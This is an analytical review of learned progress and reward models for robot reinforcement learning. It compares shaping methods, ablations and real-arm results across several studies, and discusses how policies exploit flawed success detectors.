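If training pushes the policy towards higher reward while keeping it close to the original, an outcome becomes more common when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. This explains why training increased both outcomes, even though Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes.

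Accuracy on recordings is still informative. In a simulated experiment on three tasks, Lee and colleagues trained policies on versions of a reward model with different levels of accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the policies' performance. The versions were mostly snapshots from different stages of the same model's training. A poor snapshot probably makes all kinds of errors, so its average accuracy is a good guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform. But average accuracy can miss a rare type of failure that a generally good model scores highly, and training a policy on that model may make that failure common.

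### Sensors, separate classifiers and human labels

A sensor can measure completion directly. A switch at the end of a drawer's travel works even when the gripper blocks the camera's view, so its errors are largely independent of the progress model's. But someone has to install the switch for each task, and a folded towel has no obvious place for one. Joint sensors are already part of the robot, but they measure the arm's movement, not the object's final position.

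*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) compares the two kinds of evidence on simulated attempts that a first detector has accepted. One checker uses 39 statistics of joint speed, and the other uses the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image. The main measure is the share of false completions that each checker catches. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because if 5 percent of the accepted attempts were false, a checker that accepted every attempt would be 95 percent accurate and catch none of the false ones.

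A separate classifier helps if its training data include the failures that matter. Luo and colleagues trained one on the simulator's labels for the drawer task. In a second version of the task with a different starting policy, using this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.9 points and slightly reduced wrong-drawer failures. Using Robometer raised success by 8.4 points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. A classifier trained on too little data can still be a bad reward. In Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, policies learned much more slowly from a learned yes-or-no success label than from the true one. Both rewards were yes-or-no labels, so the difference must come from the classifier's errors. Learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the true label.

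People are usually the most reliable judges of success. Lee and colleagues compared human labels with two reward models on a real robot arm, using the same learning algorithm and 20 test trials per policy.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

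Human labels gave better results on both tasks, but with 20 trials even the gap between 75 and 50 percent could be due to chance (p is about 0.19). Each policy trained for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so a person had to judge at least 86 attempts per task. That is manageable, but a training run by Luo and colleagues takes 5,040 attempts.

Luo and colleagues therefore propose that, before training, a person sort 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. The reward model then scores them all. If the wrong-object failures score above the average of the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This method gave the correct prediction in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction in advance. In a block-stacking task, they used it to identify one of three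 arrangements as risky. Stacks of the wrong block rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the software returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original position, renders the images again and has Robometer score those, so the robot gets no credit for pulling the upper drawer. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own signal. This reset isn't possible with a physical robot.

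The check before training covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that the person labels as a separate type. The policy may discover a new way to fool the detector during training, so someone has to keep checking accepted attempts. If a person reviews 100 randomly chosen accepted attempts and finds no false completions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and the policy may have changed by the time the review is finished.

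## Training on physical robots

Every attempt on a physical robot takes real time, so a progress score can help mainly by shortening training. Tan and colleagues (December 2025) and Nie and colleagues (October 2026) ran the two fullest tests of potential-based shaping on real arms. The 2026 conference version of Tan and colleagues' paper has a different title, *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Both teams also ran simulated tasks. The two studies differ in how their models learn progress and in who or what decides that a task is complete.

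### Three estimates in one potential

The model by Tan and colleagues compares two moments and outputs a hop, the change in progress relative to the distance still to go or already covered. At each step, their software makes three comparisons and turns each one into a score:

- Comparing the previous moment with the current one updates the running score.
- Comparing the starting image with the current one gives a score directly, because progress at the start is 0.
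- Comparing the goal image with the current one gives a negative hop, and the score is 1 plus that hop.

The potential is the average of the three scores. Suppose the last potential was 0.60 and the latest hop is 0.10. The running score is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64. If the comparison with the start gives 0.70 and the hop from the goal is −0.42, the other two scores are 0.70 and 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The new potential is (0.64 + 0.70 + 0.58) / 3 = 0.64.

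The comparison with the goal is most sensitive near the end. Averaging limits the drift of the running score because the next update starts from the average, so at most a third of an error in one potential carries over to the next.

For their simulated tasks, Tan and colleagues list α = 20 for the cautious update they use in unfamiliar situations. This value makes the update strict, so new evidence gets a weight of only 0.45 even when the estimates from the start and the goal are as close as 0.45 and 0.55.

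In tests on three real-robot tasks, the full potential, which averages the running score with the comparisons with the start and the goal, led to a success rate of 85.0 percent. The rate was 70.0 percent with the running score alone, 65.7 percent with only the comparison with the start, and 62.5 percent with only the comparison with the goal. The model is also adapted to each new task with one human demonstration. Without this step, the success rate was 63.2 percent.

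All these rewards had the same form, so the differences come from the quality of the score. But the score also triggers the success reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a worse potential from that of a worse success detector.

### Eight real tasks and ten simulated ones

The eight real tasks included fitting a block with four holes onto pegs, capping a pen, zipping a bag and folding a towel. Learning began with 20 to 30 demonstrations. During live practice, a person took over when the robot was about to do something unsafe, and these corrections were added to the demonstrations.

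Robots trained with shaping succeeded 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for those trained on a sparse success signal and 9.8 percent for those that only imitated 50 demonstrations. On the ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were similar, at 81.0 percent with shaping and 79.9 percent with the sparse signal, but the policies trained with shaping needed 395 attempts rather than 560.

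Training speed here is the number of attempts needed to reach 80 percent of the final success rate. In simulation, that threshold is about 65 percent success for one method and 64 for the other, so the comparison is fair. The real robots took 150 attempts with shaping and 183 without. If each method is measured against its own final rate, the robots with shaping reached about 76 percent success in 150 attempts, while those without it reached only about 54 percent in 183. Shaping's advantage in speed would then be larger than the difference between 150 and 183 attempts.

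It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the reward. According to the main text, the robots trained with the shaped reward used Cal-QL, an algorithm that starts from recorded data and continues with live practice. The baseline used ConRFT, which extends Cal-QL with a term for imitating demonstrations. The appendix, however, lists ConRFT as the algorithm for the real-robot experiments. If the main text is right, the learning algorithm changed along with the reward, and either could explain the 27-point gap.

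The simulated comparison has a similar problem. The sparse baseline used PPO, but the appendix reports the 81 percent result for ReinFlow, an algorithm for policies that turn random noise into actions step by step. The task descriptions are also inconsistent, with tasks drawn from two collections, LIBERO and RoboTwin, in the main text but from LIBERO alone in the appendix.

Tan and colleagues also changed the objects, the layout or the background for three of the real tasks. The shaped policies succeeded in 58 of 60 trials (97%) under the original conditions and in 149 of 180 (83%) after a change. Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 20 of 60 (33%) and 27 of 180 (15%). The test did not include policies trained on success alone, so it compares practice with imitation and gives little evidence about the effect of shaping.

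### What the ablation removed

Removing policy-invariant shaping had the largest effect in the paper, cutting the success rate from 85.0 to 41.3 percent on the three real tasks used to test the averaging. Tan and colleagues report that the robots reached states that were "good enough" and stayed there.

Neither the main text nor the appendices specify the reward that replaced the shaped one. The explanation refers back to the argument against undiscounted gains, so the replacement was probably Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The paper also doesn't say whether the success reward remained. The example of the hand at the drawer handle, where a failed try breaks the handle, shows how much this matters:

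| Possible replacement | Trying to finish is better than hovering if |
|---|---|
| Undiscounted gain plus success reward | the chance of success is above 40% |
| Undiscounted gain alone | the chance of success is above 80% |
| The score itself at every step | never, at a discount factor of 0.98 |

With the full method, the robots succeeded 85 percent of the time. A robot that skilled should try to finish the task under either of the first two rewards. But an untrained robot almost always fails, so hovering is better for it at first, and a robot that hovers gets no practice at finishing. If the replacement was the undiscounted gain, this lack of practice during training is the most likely reason for the drop.

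The ablation has no run with the success signal alone, so it doesn't show whether the replacement was worse than no shaping. Its three tasks are also unnamed. Unless training was shorter in the ablation, they were probably not the three from the test with changed objects and layouts, where the full method succeeded 97 percent of the time under the original conditions.

### Changing only the potential

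A partly overlapping team later ran a cleaner test of the potential in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They kept the shaping formula, used a task reward that does not depend on the progress score, and compared four versions of the progress model, with and without each of two additions.

One addition gives the model earlier frames from the current attempt as well as the two moments it compares. The other is a set of artificial failures, which the researchers made by editing frames from successful recordings so that, for example, the gripper held the wrong object or had closed on nothing. They labelled these frames with negative progress. They also made edits that didn't affect progress, such as changing the background, and left those labels unchanged.

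The simulated tests used three tasks from RoboTwin. In the real test, a robot had to fit the block with four holes onto its pegs four times in a row, and it received a reward after each insertion. (A pilot with a single reward at the end did not learn.)

| Reward | Simulated success | Real insertions, out of 80 | All four in a row, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone, longer training | 85.8% | 48 | 8 |
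| Potential with neither addition | 72.2% | 46 | 7 |
| Potential with history | 75.1% | 67 | 13 |
| Potential with edited failures | 80.6% | 50 | 9 |
| Potential with both | 86.8% | 71 | 15 |

The runs without shaping trained for longer than the shaped runs. They had 1,000 rounds of training instead of 300 in simulation, and 300 attempts instead of 200 on the real robot. The best potential matched or beat the task reward with less training. The table doesn't include a result for the task reward after the shorter training, so it can't show whether the weakest potential helped.

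The number of perfect sequences rose from 7 out of 20 with the weakest potential to 15 out of 20 with the best. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the test trials (p is about 0.02), although repeating the training could give a different result.

Which addition helped more depended on the task. On the real robot, nearly all the gain came from adding history, because the block and pegs look the same after the first insertion as after the third. In simulation, the edited failures helped more.

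Because the edited failures have negative scores, training may at first push an untrained policy toward ending attempts in failure, as in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava room.

### Drops that a clock counts as progress

Nie and colleagues also wanted a score that falls after a setback, but they used recordings of real failures instead of edited images. These recordings are hard to label. If a robot drops a cup six seconds into a ten-second recording, clock labels give 0.6 just before the drop and 0.7 a second later. A model that learns these labels perfectly produces a shaping reward of about +0.1 over that second, so it rewards the actions that led to the drop. Adding more failed attempts with clock labels would only reinforce this mistake.

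Labelling each attempt as a success or a failure doesn't solve this either, because shaping depends on when progress changed during the attempt. A failed attempt can contain real progress, and a successful one can contain a drop and a recovery.

Nie and colleagues therefore mark events within each recording and use them to constrain the scores:

| Event | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Stall | Stay within 0.02 of its value at the start of the stall |
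| Loss followed by recovery | Fall at least 0.1 below the lower of the scores before the loss and after the recovery |
| No further progress | Stay at or below its value at the last advance |
| Loss without recovery | Fall at least 0.1 below its value before the loss |

The penalty is the square of the amount by which a score misses its limit. Suppose the model outputs 0.60 before the cup falls and 0.55 once the robot has lifted it again. While the cup is on the table, the score should be at most 0.45. If the model outputs 0.62 instead, the penalty is 0.17², or about 0.03. When the reference scores are close to zero, a loss with recovery requires a smaller drop in score. Nobody has to decide what percentage of the task is complete while the cup is on the table.

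Smooth successful attempts still get clock labels, which set the overall scale. The annotated collection has 72,592 recordings of real robots, including 46,958 failures. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol and a human annotator labelled each recording independently. In one subset of 8,146 recordings, they agreed on the main type of event 88 percent of the time, and other people reviewed the disagreements.

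To find out what the events contribute, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of a progress model from the same starting point. They used each version as a potential on four long simulated tasks, with five runs per task. At the end of training, policies succeeded 46.1 percent of the time with clock labels alone and 74.7 percent with clock labels and events. Policies trained with only the success signal succeeded 27.1 percent of the time.

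Another version learned from clock labels and from comparisons between successful and failed attempts. It picked the successful attempt 98 percent of the time on these tasks, but when used as a potential it did no better than clock labels alone, at 46.9 percent. Accuracy at judging whole attempts is evidently a poor measure of how well a model tracks the step-by-step changes that shaping uses.

The version trained on events alone gave nearly constant scores, all between about 0.001 and 0.005. The scores were often in the right order, but the shaping reward was close to zero, so training with this version was in effect a repeat of training on success alone. Its policies succeeded 17.9 percent of the time, 9 percentage points less than those trained on success alone. Because the two rewards were nearly identical, this gap gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance.

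A potential can be very useful even if it misses many setbacks. In recordings where the robot lost progress and never recovered it, even the best version gave a lower score after the loss in only 54 percent of comparisons, up from 42 percent with clock labels alone.

### Forty simulated tasks

The main simulated test covers 40 tasks from the four parts of LIBERO. Each policy started from a pretrained model that had seen one demonstration per task, and reinforcement learning added small corrections to its actions. The simulator supplied an exact success signal. All three progress models served as potentials in the same formula. Each figure is an average over ten tasks, with five runs per task.

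| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| With the model by Tan and colleagues | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| With Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% | 48.0% |
| With the model by Nie and colleagues | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% | 62.5% |

The event-based model raised average success by 18.16 points over the success signal alone, while the other two raised it by 3 to 4 points. The experiment didn't test the model by Tan and colleagues at its best, because the model used only the comparison with the starting image and one demonstration per task. Robometer and the event-based model had the same 200 adaptation recordings for each part of LIBERO.

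Robometer's result on the Goal tasks is direct evidence that a potential can slow a robot's learning. Success was 10 points lower than without shaping, a difference unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). Average success took about 162,000 steps to reach 50 percent, compared with 107,000 with the success signal alone. The success signal was correct throughout, so the delay must come from the potential or from how the learning algorithm handled it. Training stopped at 200,000 steps, so the results can't show whether these policies would have caught up.

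### Thirty minutes on a real arm

Nie and colleagues used six tasks on real robot arms. Three were precise insertions of a power plug, a memory module and a network cable. The others were stacking bowls, pressing three buttons in order, and putting a cabbage, an ear of corn and a pepper on a plate.

A person, not the progress model, judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the robot received a reward of 1 only for a success. An attempt ended when it succeeded, when the operator declared a failure, or when it reached a limit of 190 to 800 steps. The operator could also stop a dangerous movement, and attempts stopped this way counted as failures in the final tests.

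The potential was zero in terminal states, but the paper doesn't describe what happened at time limits on the real arms. With a discount factor of 0.999, if the software kept the last score at the limit and ignored the critic's estimate, between 45 and 83 percent of that score would remain in the total, depending on the task.

Each reward was used to train three policies per task for 30 minutes each, including resets and reward computation. Each policy was then tested 20 times. On the insertions, average success was 60.0 percent with the event-based potential, 37.8 percent with Robometer and 23.3 percent with success alone. On the other three tasks, which were easier, it was 90.0, 81.7 and 66.7 percent. With only three policies per task, the 8.3-point lead over Robometer on the easier tasks is less certain than the larger gains over success alone.

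The comparison within each task was well controlled because every reward was tested with the same learning algorithm, starting policy and demonstrations. The 30 minutes don't include preparing the progress model, which needed five successful and five flawed attempts at each task. A person spent about one minute per task marking the events in the flawed attempts.

### Longer runs and independent checks

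Thirty minutes of training may be too short to show how well the policies would eventually perform. Nie and colleagues trained one more pair of policies on the power plug task, each until the robot succeeded ten times in a row. This took 15 minutes with shaping and about 45 with the success signal alone, so the robot without shaping did learn the task, but after the main test's 30-minute limit.

The simulated results were also still changing at the cut-off. On the Object tasks, success with the event-based potential rose from 72.2 percent after 200,000 steps to 84.6 percent after 300,000. The paper gives no matching figure for the success signal alone, so the gap between the two could have grown or shrunk. Nobody in these studies trained both kinds of policy on real arms until both stopped improving.

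Independent checks of completion are missing too. Tan and colleagues don't describe who or what judged their final trials, and they used the model itself to judge success during training. Nie and colleagues relied on human operators, but don't say whether they knew which reward the robot had been trained with. For the insertions, the hardware could provide a check, since a fully inserted plug closes a circuit and a working network cable establishes a connection.

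The studies give much better evidence about the quality of the potential than about the form of the reward. Several comparisons change the potential but keep the formula, and success within a fixed budget varies widely. On real robots, the evidence about form comes from a single ablation, in which the replacement reward is unspecified. A direct test would train the same arm with the event-based score used first as a potential and then as an auxiliary bonus, with a person judging success in both cases.
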